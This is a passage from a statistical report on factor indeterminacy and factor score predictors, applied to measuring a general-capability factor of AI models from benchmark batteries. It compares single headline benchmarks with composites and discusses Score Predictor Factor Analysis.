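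McDonald (1974) also held that a factor is uniquely defined even though its values are indeterminate. He rejected Guttman's minimum and wanted to return to the older measures of indeterminacy, which he found led to no disturbing conclusions. The choice of measure affects how good a battery looks. A ρ of .73 sounds respectable, but the same battery has a minimum of .07, which sounds disastrous. Guttman's figure is a worst case, but it is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether the battery excludes a particular rival.

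Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, objects that the argument is about what makes a variable a common factor. He thinks the only criterion is whether the variable satisfies the equations of the factor model, and when the model fits, infinitely many variables do. In his view, the idea of one true factor with an unknown value comes from metaphors and other meanings of the word "factor" that are not part of the mathematics.

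Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty, but considers the posterior distribution another description of indeterminacy, not a solution to it. The distribution's most probable value, f̂, differs statistically from the factor. In battery A, f̂ has a variance of .53, but the factor model requires a variance of 1.

The intervals also assume a normal distribution. Johnson notes that the arbitrary part could just as well be skewed, which might imply a small group with exceptionally high ability and no similar group at the bottom. The data are consistent with either shape, and he sees no neutral way to assign probabilities to all the possible shapes. As a partial remedy, he suggests Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To guarantee a probability of at least 95%, the range must extend 4.47 standard deviations on either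 side of the mean. For battery A, this gives f̂ ± 3.05, which is too wide to be of much use. For battery B, the margin is .79, compared with .35 under the normal distribution.

Bartholomew's approach makes sense if researchers have independent reasons to believe in a single cause. If they had evidence that one property of AI models, such as the amount of computing used to train them, produced all the correlations, the rival factors would be wrong guesses about that property. But this evidence would have to come from outside the factor analysis.

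### Replacing the factor with a component

Another response is to drop the unobserved variable. In 1976 Peter Schönemann and Steiger described *regression component* models, in which a weighted sum of the benchmark scores replaces the factor. An analyst chooses the weights, computes the sum for each AI model and uses regression to find out how each benchmark depends on it. Principal component analysis is the best-known example. Everything in such a model has a known value, so there are no rival solutions for the scores.

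However, a component cannot fully explain the correlations between tests. Steiger acknowledges that removing the component always leaves some correlation among what remains of the tests. In battery A, any two benchmarks correlate .16, but they correlate −.20 after controlling for the sum of all six. Controlling for the sum removes too much because the sum contains the unique part of each benchmark as well as what they share.

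Johnson connects indeterminacy to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they should have a common cause, and the correlation should disappear once that cause is held constant. According to Johnson, a linear model cannot both satisfy this principle and be determinate. He therefore disagrees that scientists can drop the arbitrary part of a factor as a fiction. Dropping it means denying that an unobserved common cause accounts for the correlations, and that denial might be false.

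Defining a public index as a component may be a reasonable trade-off. Anyone with the scores could calculate how well a headline benchmark correlates with the index, because it involves no hidden variable. But "general capability" would then mean a weighted total of scores on certain benchmarks. That total could not explain why AI models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming, and its definition would change whenever the list of benchmarks did.

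### Letting the battery grow

The last response is to keep the unobserved cause and try to determine it with more tests. In the 1930s the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed that the arbitrary part of Spearman's g disappears as the number of tests approaches infinity. *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) makes this the foundation of psychological measurement. It treats the items on a test as a selection from an infinite domain of possible items, and the whole domain, rather than the selection, defines the attribute uniquely.

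Peeters proves a general version of the result for any finite number of factors. The number of benchmarks that load on each factor must grow in proportion to the size of the battery, and their loadings must stay above some minimum strength. With one factor, these conditions are sufficient because S grows without limit if every new benchmark adds at least some fixed amount, however small. As S grows, ρ² = S / (1 + S) approaches 1.

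If the loadings shrink toward zero as benchmarks are added, even an infinite battery can leave the factor indeterminate. Suppose the first benchmark has a loading of .85 and each later one adds half as much to S as the one before. S can never exceed 5.21, so ρ stays below .92 and the minimum correlation stays below .68. A long series of increasingly specialised benchmarks could have this problem.

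No real battery is infinite, but Peeters sees good prospects for data with hundreds or thousands of variables. Although AI benchmarks contain thousands of individual questions, those from the same benchmark usually share a format, a subject and a harness. Adding more questions to the same few benchmarks would measure these shared influences more precisely, but separating them from the factor requires a larger number of different benchmarks.

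Steiger has a more basic objection to the infinite domain. Its supporters assume that the factors in the current tests will also account for all the tests not yet given, but they do not explain how to define the domain without circularity. If a test belongs to the domain because it measures the factor, and the factor is whatever the tests in the domain measure, each definition depends on the other.

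Stanley Mulaik proposed in 1990 that researchers add new tests in a series of studies and see whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger was not persuaded. If the factors hold up, they are exactly as determinate as the latest battery makes them, and the usual formula still applies. If they do not, researchers can say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or that the people tested were different, and most such excuses do not lead to anything testable.

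This seems too harsh on Mulaik's proposal, since a larger battery that still fits one factor does leave less room for rivals. But the proposal does not show that the factor in the larger battery is the one the researchers started with. Johnson imagines four tests in which people mentally rotate objects, and a fifth in which they work out which way they are facing after a walk. The factor in the larger battery might still be mental rotation, or a broader spatial reasoning ability. Johnson suspects that there may be no fact that settles the question.

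### When anyone can build a benchmark

The circularity is a practical problem for AI because developers can produce new benchmarks whenever they like. Suppose the two developers in the thought experiment each build twelve ordinary benchmarks instead of perfect tests. The first developer's benchmarks load .85 on f′, the second's load .85 on f″, and each benchmark's unique part is unrelated to anything else. Each developer adds the new benchmarks to battery A.

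Each developer now has a battery of eighteen benchmarks that fits a one-factor model perfectly. The six original benchmarks still load .40, and ρ has risen from .73 to .985. The best composites of the two batteries correlate only .13, even though both developers have almost eliminated the indeterminacy by the usual standards. If the developers continue in the same way, ρ approaches 1 in both batteries while the correlation between their composites falls towards .07, so the two series of benchmarks determine different factors.

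Adding benchmarks to a battery can therefore settle what general capability is only if they are chosen by some criterion other than the factor itself. High loadings are not enough, because all twenty-four new benchmarks load .85 in the battery they were built for. An index maker could instead define the domain by its tasks, such as the work done in a published list of occupations, and draw benchmarks from it by a fixed procedure before seeing any results. Peeters likewise warns that analysing an arbitrary collection of items will not reveal a usable factor, and recommends sampling from a domain with some prior idea of what the factors are.

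Such a rule removes the circularity, but the factor would then represent general capability only for the work on that list. Another list, chosen just as carefully, might define a different factor. Finding out would require testing AI models on both sets of benchmarks.

The benchmarks already in the battery limit how far the results can diverge. If the two developers had started from battery B, their two factors would correlate at least .94, as long as the twelve original benchmarks kept their loadings of .85. The choice of new benchmarks therefore makes little difference to the factor in a battery like B, but largely determines it in a battery like A.

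## When one benchmark reproduces the correlations better than a composite

Neither a headline benchmark nor a composite can recover the factor scores exactly, but either can be used in place of the factor to account for the correlations between benchmark results. In their paper on the exchange between Spearman and Wilson, Beauducel and Hilger proved that a single benchmark sometimes does this better than a composite, even though the composite uses more information. If a battery contains only a few benchmarks and their loadings are low, the benchmark with the highest loading reproduces the correlations more accurately than the composite that correlates best with the factor. The composite is more accurate when the battery is larger or the loadings are higher.

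### Putting a predictor in the factor's place

Structural similarity is how well a factor score predictor reproduces the correlations that the factor would reproduce. Under the factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with the factor. To test a predictor, we multiply the benchmarks' correlations with the predictor instead. Beauducel and Leue's *Scales imply models* applies the same idea to scales that add up several items. Such a scale implies its own model, in which the loadings are the correlations between the items and the total.

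For example, the best composite of the three benchmarks with loadings of .90, .80 and .70 correlates .96, .86 and .75 with them, more than the factor does. The .90 benchmark correlates 1 with itself and .72 and .63 with the other two. Multiplying these values in pairs, separately for the composite and the .90 benchmark, gives the following correlations.

| Loadings of the pair | Factor | Best composite | .90 benchmark alone |
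|---|---|---|---|
| .90 and .80 | .72 | .82 | .72 |
| .90 and .70 | .63 | .72 | .63 |
| .80 and .70 | .56 | .64 | .45 |

The composite overstates all three correlations, while the single indicator matches two exactly and understates the third. Summing the squared errors over the off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix, where each pair appears twice, gives .050 for the composite and .023 for the single indicator. The single indicator therefore has the higher structural similarity, even though it correlates less strongly with the factor (.90, compared with .94 for the composite).

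The diagonal entries do not count, because each is a benchmark's correlation with itself, which is 1 whether or not the benchmarks have anything in common. Some methods of factor analysis ignore them for the same reason. Harman and Jones, in *Factor Analysis by Minimizing Residuals (Minres)*, developed a procedure that chooses the loadings that minimize the sum of squared off-diagonal errors. Beauducel and Hilger judge factor score predictors by the same criterion.

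The case for the criterion is theoretical. If researchers interpret a factor as the cause of the correlations among benchmarks, a good substitute should be able to play the same role, which means it has to predict the benchmarks. A high correlation between the substitute and the factor does not establish this, because it measures how well the benchmarks predict the factor.

Beauducel and Hilger acknowledge that the criterion does not solve indeterminacy, because all the rival factors for a battery reproduce its correlations equally well.

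### What the standard composites imply

Statisticians compute factor scores in several ways. The regression method maximizes the correlation with the factor. With several factors, Bartlett's method keeps each score free of influence from the other factors, the Anderson–Rubin method produces uncorrelated scores, and McDonald's method gives the scores the same correlations as the factors. In 2007 Beauducel showed that all four methods reproduce the same correlations between the observed variables, and that these generally differ from the correlations the factors themselves reproduce.

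With one factor, all four methods weight each benchmark in proportion to its loading divided by its uniqueness. They differ only in the scale of the final score, which does not affect its correlations, so switching between them does not change a composite's structural similarity.

The one-factor version of the result uses the sum S from the calculation of determinacy, in which each benchmark contributes its communality divided by its uniqueness:

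correlation implied by the composite = λᵢλⱼ × (1 + 1/S) = λᵢλⱼ / ρ²

The true correlation is λᵢλⱼ, so the composite overstates every correlation in the battery by the same percentage. The excess arises because each benchmark is part of the sum. It is 14% for the three benchmarks above, 88% in battery A and 3% in battery B. In batteries with several factors and small loadings, the regression method also overstates the correlations between the factors, according to *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* (2023).

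### Two benchmarks, then three

With only two benchmarks, a single indicator always reproduces their correlation exactly, because it correlates 1 with itself and r with the other benchmark, and 1 × r = r. The composite of two benchmarks from battery A would imply a correlation of .58, but the true value is .16. Beauducel and Hilger prove that the single indicator is also exact in larger batteries with several uncorrelated factors, as long as each factor has just two benchmarks.

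This theorem is weaker evidence for single indicators than it may seem, because the equation 1 × r = r holds for any benchmark, including a very poor one. The exact match is therefore not evidence of the benchmark's quality. The match would be just as exact if the analyst chose the benchmark with the lower loading.

With a third benchmark, the single indicator still reproduces its correlations with the other two exactly. It reproduces the correlation between those two only if that correlation equals the product of their correlations with the indicator. Thomson gave this condition for a test of pure g, and Beauducel and Hilger consider it possible but very unlikely.

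They then compare the errors for three benchmarks with equal loadings. If r = λ² is the correlation between any two of them, the sums of squared errors are

single indicator: 2(r − r²)²

composite: 6[(1 − r)/3]²

The two sums are equal when r² = 1/3, which means a loading of .76. Below that loading, the single indicator is more accurate.

The share of exact matches shrinks as the battery grows. With p benchmarks, the single indicator reproduces 2(p − 1) off-diagonal entries exactly and generally misses the other (p − 1)(p − 2). It therefore matches 10 of 30 entries for six benchmarks and 22 of 132 for twelve.

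A further theorem shows that as the benchmarks' loadings approach zero, their true correlations also approach zero, but the correlations implied by the composite approach 1/p, where p is the number of benchmarks. A composite of six unrelated benchmarks would imply a correlation of .17 between every pair, while a single indicator would correctly imply none. Beauducel and Hilger conclude that the single indicator's advantage comes less from its own precision than from how badly composites perform when the correlations are few and small.

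### The crossover for any number of benchmarks

Beauducel and Hilger derived the crossover algebraically only for three benchmarks and used simulations for larger batteries. When loadings are equal, deriving the formula for any number of benchmarks takes only a few more steps, which are this report's own calculation.

Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?*, show that with one factor and equal loadings

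ρ² = p / (1/λ² + p − 1)

Dividing the true correlation r by ρ² gives the correlation that the composite implies for every pair:

r / ρ² = r + (1 − r)/p

The composite is therefore too high by (1 − r)/p in all p(p − 1) off-diagonal entries. A single indicator is exact in its own row and column of the matrix. Everywhere else it implies r × r = r², which is too low by r(1 − r). The sums of squared errors are

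composite: (p − 1)(1 − r)² / p

single indicator: (p − 1)(p − 2) r²(1 − r)²

The single indicator's total divided by the composite's is p(p − 2)r². This ratio is below 1, and the single indicator is more accurate, when

λ < [p(p − 2)]^(−1/4)

For three benchmarks, the formula gives a threshold of .76, the same value Beauducel and Hilger found. The threshold drops to .59 for four benchmarks, .45 for six, .33 for ten and .30 for twelve. Battery A has six benchmarks with loadings of .40, just below its threshold. Battery B has twelve with loadings of .85, far above its threshold.

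| | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation between any two benchmarks | .16 | .72 |
| Implied by the composite | .30 | .75 |
| Implied by the single indicator, for pairs that include it | .16 | .72 |
| Implied by the single indicator, for all other pairs | .03 | .52 |
| Sum of squared errors, composite | .59 | .07 |
| Sum of squared errors, single indicator | .36 | 4.42 |

In battery A, the composite nearly doubles the correlations, and its total error is about 60% higher than the single indicator's. In battery B, the composite is almost exact, while the single indicator reproduces correlations of .72 as .52 and has more than sixty times the composite's total error.

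The threshold is close to 1/√(p − 1) in all but the smallest batteries, so it falls as benchmarks are added. For a battery of 41 benchmarks, the number the ECI uses, it would be .16. A single benchmark could then do better than a composite only if the typical benchmark shared less than 3% of its variance with the factor.

### Pairs that include the headline benchmark

These totals favor the single indicator because they include its own correlations with the other benchmarks, which it reproduces by construction. In battery A, five of the 15 benchmark pairs include the single indicator, and nearly all of its advantage comes from those five. On the other ten pairs, its error is .134, close to the composite's .140.

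Whether those pairs should count depends on the purpose. Beauducel and Hilger want a predictor that reproduces the whole set of correlations, so they include them. But someone who claims that a headline benchmark explains why the *other* benchmarks are correlated should leave them out, because a benchmark's correlation with itself does not explain anything.

Without these pairs, and with equal loadings, the single indicator's error is r(1 − r) and the composite's is (1 − r)/p. The single indicator is therefore more accurate only if r < 1/p, or λ < 1/√p. The table compares this stricter threshold with the one above. Both columns are this report's own calculations.

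| Number of benchmarks | Threshold, all pairs | Threshold, only pairs without the single indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .76 | .58 |
| 4 | .59 | .50 |
| 5 | .51 | .45 |
| 6 | .45 | .41 |
| 8 | .38 | .35 |
| 10 | .33 | .32 |
| 12 | .30 | .29 |
| 20 | .23 | .22 |

The choice of which pairs to count matters most when there are few benchmarks. With three benchmarks that all have loadings of .70, the single benchmark reproduces the correlations better if all pairs count, but the composite does better if only some do. With ten or more benchmarks, the thresholds under the two choices are nearly the same.

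When the loadings are unequal, the headline benchmark is more accurate in the stricter comparison exactly when the other benchmarks together contribute less than 1 to S. This follows from comparing the two errors. For any pair that does not include the headline benchmark, the composite overstates the correlation by a fraction 1/S, while the headline benchmark understates it by a fraction equal to its own uniqueness. The headline benchmark's own loading does not affect this condition, because a higher loading also improves the composite.

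A contribution of 1 from the other benchmarks corresponds to a determinacy coefficient of .707 for those benchmarks alone, and at that value two rival factors can be completely uncorrelated. So a headline benchmark reproduces the correlations among the other benchmarks better than a composite does only if those benchmarks alone determine the factor very poorly. In the example with loadings of .90, .80 and .70, the two weaker benchmarks contribute 2.74, so the composite is closer for the one pair that excludes the headline benchmark. The true correlation for that pair is .56, while the composite implies .64 and the headline benchmark implies .45.

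If we count all pairs, however, a headline benchmark has a larger advantage when it stands out from the rest of the battery. Suppose we replace one benchmark in battery A with a much better one, whose loading is .85. The sum of squared errors is now .04 for this headline benchmark and .13 for the composite. If we add six more benchmarks with loadings of .40, for a total of twelve, the headline benchmark is still slightly ahead, with .22 compared with .24 for the composite. On the pairs in this larger battery that exclude the headline benchmark, the composite is clearly better, with .13 compared with .22.

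### Simulations with known correlations

Beauducel and Hilger ran two simulation studies to cover more kinds of batteries. In one, they calculated the correlations directly from chosen loadings, so there was no sampling error. The models had one to ten factors, with two to ten indicators each, and every indicator loaded on only one factor. Average loadings ranged from .25 to .95.

These models came in four versions. The factors were either uncorrelated or correlated .40 with one another, and the loadings on each factor were either all equal or split, with half .10 above the average and half .10 below. In the versions with unequal loadings, the average went no higher than .85 so that no loading came too close to 1.

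For each model, they computed the mean squared error of the off-diagonal correlations for the standard composites and for single indicators. The composites were more accurate only when the loadings were large and each factor had many indicators. Correlated factors barely changed this pattern. Unequal loadings slightly reduced the errors of both methods, but the points at which composites became more accurate stayed about the same.

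Beauducel and Hilger concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, single indicators reproduce the correlations more accurately than composites when loadings are .40 or less and each factor has at most six indicators. Composites are more accurate when loadings are above .60 and each factor has more than six indicators.

The rule agrees with the formula for equal loadings but leaves out many cases that the formula can decide. Neither half of the rule covers eight benchmarks with loadings of .50, where the composite is clearly better because the threshold is .38. The rule also does not cover four benchmarks with loadings of .85, where the composite is better, or three with loadings of .70, where the single indicator is better. The formula is the better guide when the loadings are roughly equal.

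Neither is reliable when one benchmark is much better than the others. The simulated loadings differed by at most .20 within a factor, so they did not include a case like the benchmark with a loading of .85 among eleven with loadings of .40. In that case, the single benchmark is more accurate than the composite, even though the battery is large. For such a battery, an analyst should calculate both sums of squared errors from the estimated loadings.

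### Simulations with sampling error

In practice, analysts estimate loadings from a limited number of cases. In their other simulation study, Beauducel and Hilger therefore drew random samples of 150, 300 or 900 cases. The study covered one, three or nine factors, with three to ten indicators each and average loadings of .40, .60 or .80. As before, they varied whether the loadings were equal and whether the factors were correlated. They generated and factor-analysed 5,000 data sets for each of the 720 conditions.

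The rule of thumb held for one and three factors. Single indicators were more accurate when the average loading was .40 and each factor had no more than six indicators. The pattern was clearer in larger samples, which makes sense because their estimated loadings are closer to the true ones. Benchmark data may be less favourable than any of these conditions, since the smallest simulated samples had 150 cases and few AI models have complete results.

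With nine factors, the difference between the methods almost disappeared. Beauducel and Hilger had not expected this, and recommend composites in such cases because they do better on other criteria, such as correlation with the factor.

Averaging may account for part of the near-tie. With nine uncorrelated factors and six indicators each, more than 90% of the pairs combine indicators of different factors. Their true correlation is zero, and both methods reproduce it correctly apart from sampling error. Including these pairs in the mean pulls the difference between the methods towards zero without changing which is more accurate within each factor. But this explanation is incomplete, because it should also apply to the simulations without sampling error, where Beauducel and Hilger report no effect of the number of factors.

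The near-tie has little bearing on a claim about one general capability, because that claim assumes a single factor. It would matter for a proposal to represent each of many separate abilities with one benchmark, such as one for coding, one for mathematics and one for computer use.

### Finding the best single indicator

Replacing the factor with a single benchmark requires first identifying the benchmark with the highest loading. In batteries A and B, any benchmark will do because all the loadings are equal. When the loadings differ, sampling error can obscure which one is highest.

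Beauducel and Hilger (2020), in *Score Predictor Factor Analysis as model for the identification of single-item indicators*, measured how often factor analysis identifies a factor's one good indicator. Each factor in their simulation had one good indicator with a loading between .50 and .80, two weak ones with loadings of .30, and seven variables with no loading. They generated 1,000 samples for each condition and counted a success when the good indicator's estimated loading was at least .05 above every competing loading. With two factors, ordinary factor analysis had the following success rates.

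| Loading of the good indicator | 200 cases | 400 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 22.8% | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| .60 | 28.9% | 52.8% | 88.1% |
| .70 | 38.5% | 69.0% | 97.4% |
| .80 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 99.9% |

Even an indicator with a loading of .80, far above the .30 of its nearest competitors, stood out in only about half of the samples of 200, and in only 25% when there were eight factors. These rates probably understate how often an analyst would choose correctly, because a good indicator that came first by a margin of .03 still counted as a failure. The many irrelevant variables also made the task harder than it would be if every benchmark measured the same factor.

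Single indicators have their clearest advantage over composites in batteries with weak loadings, but weak loadings are also the hardest to estimate accurately. An analyst with results for a few dozen AI models might know that some benchmark would reproduce the correlations better than a composite, but be unable to tell which one.

### Composites that fit the correlations better

The composite compared with a single benchmark so far was weighted to correlate as highly as possible with the factor. An analyst could instead choose the weights for structural similarity, and *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2019) presents a method for doing this. Ordinary factor analysis finds loadings that reproduce the correlations and then uses them to compute composites. The new method searches for loadings whose composites themselves reproduce the correlations as closely as possible.

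They tested it on models with three factors and three or five indicators per factor. At the start, one indicator of each factor had a loading of 1 and the others .50. They then lowered the perfect loading in steps of .01 until it almost equaled the others. Throughout, the new composites had smaller errors than the standard ones, which had smaller errors than principal components. The new and standard composites became more alike as the largest loading approached 1, as one would expect from Spearman's argument about a perfect test.

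Beauducel and Hilger also applied the method to real data from 474 people in Germany, who answered six questions about mathematics and six about economics. The typical error in the reproduced correlations was .008 for principal components, .007 for the standard composites and .004 for the new ones. All three errors are very small, so the improvement would hardly matter in practice.

The change in the loadings is more informative. The loading of the best economics question rose from .62 in the ordinary analysis to .97 with the new method, where none of the other five loaded above .37. The best mathematics question rose from .64 to .85. With no restrictions on the loadings, the new method moved towards representing each factor with one question, although it still used the others.

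A similar compromise works in battery A. We can form a composite from the full score on one main benchmark plus a tenth of the score on each of the other five. By this report's own calculation, this composite implies correlations of .28 for pairs that include the main benchmark and .08 for the rest, against a true value of .16. Its sum of squared errors is .26, compared with .36 for the single benchmark and .59 for the equally weighted composite. The other five scores can therefore improve the result if they receive much smaller weights, even in a battery where one benchmark alone does better than the equally weighted composite.

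## What the single benchmark's advantage does not show

In battery A, a single benchmark reproduces the correlations better than the composite that correlates best with the factor. Most of this advantage comes from an error in the composite, and the composite still ranks AI models more accurately, so the advantage does not show that the single benchmark is the better measure of general capability. The thresholds and the figures for the invented batteries below are this report's own calculations.

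### Why composites overshoot

A composite correlates with each benchmark in it because both depend on the factor and because the composite includes the benchmark's unique part. In battery A, each benchmark correlates .55 with the sum of all six. The factor accounts for .29 of this and the benchmark's unique part for the other .26. Estimating the correlation between two benchmarks by multiplying their correlations with the composite gives .30 (.55 × .55), but the actual correlation is .16.

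In battery B, the benchmark's unique variance accounts for only .03 of the .86 correlation. The battery has twelve benchmarks, and each has little unique variance.

In battery A, the headline benchmark has a correlation of 1 with itself and .16 with any other benchmark, whereas the factor would have a correlation of .40 with each of them. Using the headline benchmark in place of the factor therefore makes the first correlation too high and the second too low. These errors cancel in every pair that includes the headline benchmark, because 1 × .16 equals .40 × .40, but they don't cancel in the other pairs.

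We can remove this self-correlation from both methods by leaving each pair of benchmarks out of the composite used for that pair. In battery A, a composite of the remaining four benchmarks implies a correlation of .07 for the pair, which is still well below .16 but closer to it than the .03 implied by a single benchmark outside the pair.

Under the one-factor model, the composite always does at least as well as the single benchmark in this comparison. Each method multiplies the true correlation by the square of its own correlation with the factor. The composite includes the single benchmark along with any others outside the pair, so its correlation with the factor is at least as high. The two methods tie only when the other benchmarks add no information about the factor, as in a battery of three, where excluding the pair leaves just one benchmark.

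An index maker could not publish such a composite, because it changes from pair to pair and an index needs one score for each AI model. But the comparison separates the effect of self-correlation from the amount of information each method provides about the factor, and it shows that the single benchmark provides no more information than the composite at any loading.

### Worse than assuming no correlation

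In a weak battery, the composite's error can exceed the correlations themselves. With p benchmarks and equal loadings, the composite overstates every correlation by (1 − λ²)/p. Someone who simply assumed that the benchmarks were uncorrelated would understate every correlation by λ². The composite is therefore worse than this assumption when

λ² < 1/(p + 1)

For six benchmarks, this means a loading below .378, and for twelve, a loading below .277. Battery A, with loadings of .40, is just above the six-benchmark limit. Its composite has a sum of squared errors of .59, compared with .77 for assuming no correlation and .36 for the single benchmark.

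Suppose that six benchmarks each have a loading of .35 and that a seventh consists of random numbers unrelated to the other six. The best composite gives the random numbers a weight of zero, and its sum of squared errors is .64. Using the random numbers as the single indicator gives a sum of only .45, because they imply that no two benchmarks are correlated. Using one of the six real benchmarks instead lowers the sum to .23.

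Random numbers can therefore be a better substitute for the factor than the best composite, judged by structural similarity, even though they contain no information about any AI model's capability. This supports Beauducel and Hilger's view that the single benchmark does better mainly because composites do so badly.

### Three older criteria

Statisticians judged factor score predictors by other criteria before Beauducel and Hilger proposed structural similarity. They list three from a 2001 paper by the psychologist James Grice:

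- *Validity*: the predictor should correlate as highly as possible with its own factor.
- *Univocality*: it should correlate with the other factors only as much as its own factor does.
- *Correlational accuracy*: the predictors of different factors should correlate with one another as the factors do.

No standard method satisfies all three in every case. Grice's companion page, *Resources for Computing and Evaluating Factor Scores* (Oklahoma State University), assigns a different method to each: regression scores for validity, Bartlett's scores for univocality (if the factors are uncorrelated) and a method by ten Berge and colleagues for correlational accuracy. DiStefano, Zhu and Mîndrilă (2009), in *Understanding and Using Factor Scores*, likewise conclude that researchers have to choose which property they need most.

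A small gain on one criterion sometimes comes with a large loss on another. *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* compares regression scores with scores that preserve the correlations between factors. In simulated models with average loadings of .40, regression scores correlated .80 with their factors on average, while the correlation-preserving scores correlated .79. But the regression scores for different factors correlated .41 with one another on average, when the true correlation was .30.

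The paper also includes data from 242 primary school children who answered questions about gender roles on three occasions. Here too, regression scores correlated more strongly with the factors than the alternative did, by about .01, but overstated the correlations between factors by about .10. The paper therefore recommends regression scores for immediate decisions about individuals, and the alternative for scores used in further analysis. An index with separate regression scores for coding and mathematics might rank AI models well on each, but make the two abilities look more closely related than they are.

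If there is only one common factor, univocality and correlational accuracy don't apply, because both concern relations with other factors. In battery A, different predictors do better on the two remaining criteria, validity and structural similarity.

| | Battery A, composite | Battery A, single benchmark | Battery B, composite | Battery B, single benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the factor | .73 | .40 | .98 | .85 |
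| Chance of ranking two AI models correctly | 76% | 63% | 94% | 82% |
| Correlation with the same measure from an equivalent battery | .53 | .16 | .97 | .72 |
| Sum of squared errors in the correlations | .59 | .36 | .07 | 4.42 |

The percentages assume normal distributions.

### Ranking AI models

Validity is the criterion that matters for ranking AI models. In battery A, a single benchmark puts 37 of every 100 random pairs of models in the wrong order, while the composite puts 24 in the wrong order. A buyer who chose the single benchmark because of its structural similarity would make about 50% more mistakes than one who used the composite.

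The ranking should also hold when someone measures the same factor with different benchmarks. In *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors*, Beauducel, Harms and Hilger (2016) imagine a second battery that fits the same factor model but shares no unique variance with the first. They define a predictor's reliability as the correlation between its values from the two batteries. By this definition, regression scores are at least as reliable as Bartlett's or McDonald's, because they correlate most highly with the factor.

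With one factor, this reliability is the square of the predictor's correlation with the factor. If two institutes each built a battery like A, their composites would correlate .53. If each instead used one benchmark from its battery, the two benchmarks would correlate only .16, so the institutes could publish very different rankings.

This definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of reliability, because Beauducel and colleagues follow the psychologist Lee Cronbach in treating an item's specific content as error, even if that content is perfectly stable.

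### Explaining the correlations

Beauducel and Hilger accept that many people will care more about the correlation with the factor, but they question whether that correlation should take priority in a method designed to account for the correlations between variables.

However, an analyst who only wants to explain the correlations can do so with the loadings and does not need a score for any AI model. Structural similarity matters when the analyst needs an observed score to use in place of the factor.

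For example, a researcher may want to know whether a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark are related for any reason besides general capability. The usual approach is to control for general capability, which should reduce the correlation to zero if it is the only link between them.

In battery A, neither the single benchmark nor the composite of all six is a usable control. Controlling for a third benchmark reduces the correlation only from .16 to .14, while controlling for the composite changes it to −.20. The single benchmark's result is closer to the correct answer of zero, as its structural similarity would suggest, but only because controlling for it barely changes the original correlation.

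In battery B, the correlation between the mathematics and coding benchmarks is .42 after controlling for the headline benchmark, but −.09 after controlling for the composite. A researcher who controlled only for the headline benchmark could easily believe that mathematics and coding were specially connected, although the two benchmarks share only the factor.

### A method that changes the factor

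*Score Predictor Factor Analysis* (SPFA) appears to resolve the conflict between the criteria. It chooses loadings so that the resulting composites reproduce the correlations as well as possible. Beauducel and Hilger (2020) prove that the method's best composites correlate perfectly with its factors, which leaves no indeterminacy. The composites also match the factors in their correlations with one another and in the correlations they reproduce between the observed variables.

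A factor in this method is itself a weighted sum of the observed scores, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Beauducel and Hilger acknowledge that the method is a form of regression component analysis. Knowing a component's exact value does not remove the uncertainty about the common factor the analyst set out to measure.

The main objection is that the new variable may be a worse measure of that factor. When Beauducel and Hilger introduced the method in 2019, they compared its scores with the original factors in simulated data. When the factor model fitted the data perfectly, standard composites always correlated more highly with the factors than the new scores did. Even principal components did better than the new scores when the largest loading on each factor was below .70.

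Battery A shows how much the choice of weights can change what a composite measures. Giving one main benchmark full weight and the other five a tenth each reproduces the correlations better than equal weights do, but the resulting composite correlates only .54 with the factor, compared with .73 for the equally weighted composite.

The choice of main benchmark is also arbitrary, since all six have the same loading. Two such composites with different main benchmarks reproduce the correlations equally well but correlate only .45 with each other. Equal weights do not maximize structural similarity in battery A, so any method that does has to favour some benchmarks over others that are just as good.

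Beauducel and Hilger's 2019 simulations produced a similar result. They created data with three main factors, each with five indicators that all loaded .50. They then added fifty minor factors, which together made up 30% of the total variance, to represent the many small influences that a factor model leaves out. The highest loadings on the three factors were .62, .56 and .58 in ordinary factor analysis, and .98, .92 and .90 in SPFA. From the SPFA loadings, a researcher might have concluded that each factor had a nearly perfect indicator, when in fact all five indicators measured their main factor equally well.

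SPFA does better when each factor has an indicator that loads very highly on it. In another version of the simulation, one indicator of each factor had an original loading of .95. Ordinary factor analysis estimated these loadings at .73, .87 and .76, while SPFA estimated them at .96, .98 and .94. With this much interference from minor factors, and original top loadings above .75, SPFA scores also correlated more highly with the main factors than standard composites did. When the minor factors made up only 20% of the variance, the standard composites were usually better.

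SPFA may therefore suit a researcher who already has good reason to expect one excellent benchmark for each factor. A loading of .98 from SPFA is not such a reason, because SPFA can produce a similar value when every benchmark is equally mediocre.

### Picking the wrong benchmark

Small samples make it hard to identify the benchmark with the highest loading, and SPFA only partly solves this. Beauducel and Hilger's 2020 simulations compared SPFA with ordinary factor analysis in 36 combinations of sample size, number of factors and top loading. The table shows how often each method found the best indicator with a lead of at least .05.

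| Number of factors | Loading of the best indicator | Cases | Ordinary factor analysis | SPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .50 | 200 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | .50 | 1,000 | 44% | 60% |
| 5 | .80 | 200 | 30% | 39% |
| 5 | .80 | 1,000 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | .80 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 100% |

SPFA had the higher success rate in every condition, but the counting method probably favored it. When Beauducel and Hilger required a lead of .10, the success rate of ordinary factor analysis fell from 44% to 30%, while SPFA's stayed at 60%. SPFA exaggerates the gaps between loadings, so the highest-loading indicator usually has a large lead.

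These success rates do not distinguish between two kinds of failure. Either no indicator has a clear lead and the analyst knows the result is inconclusive, or the wrong indicator has a clear lead and the analyst gets no warning. A method that widens the gaps between indicators may turn some failures of the first kind into the second, which would be worse for someone choosing a headline benchmark.

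A method can be better at finding the best indicator but worse at estimating the loadings as a whole. With two factors and top loadings of .50 or .60, SPFA identified the best indicator more often than ordinary factor analysis did, but recovered the overall pattern of loadings less accurately.

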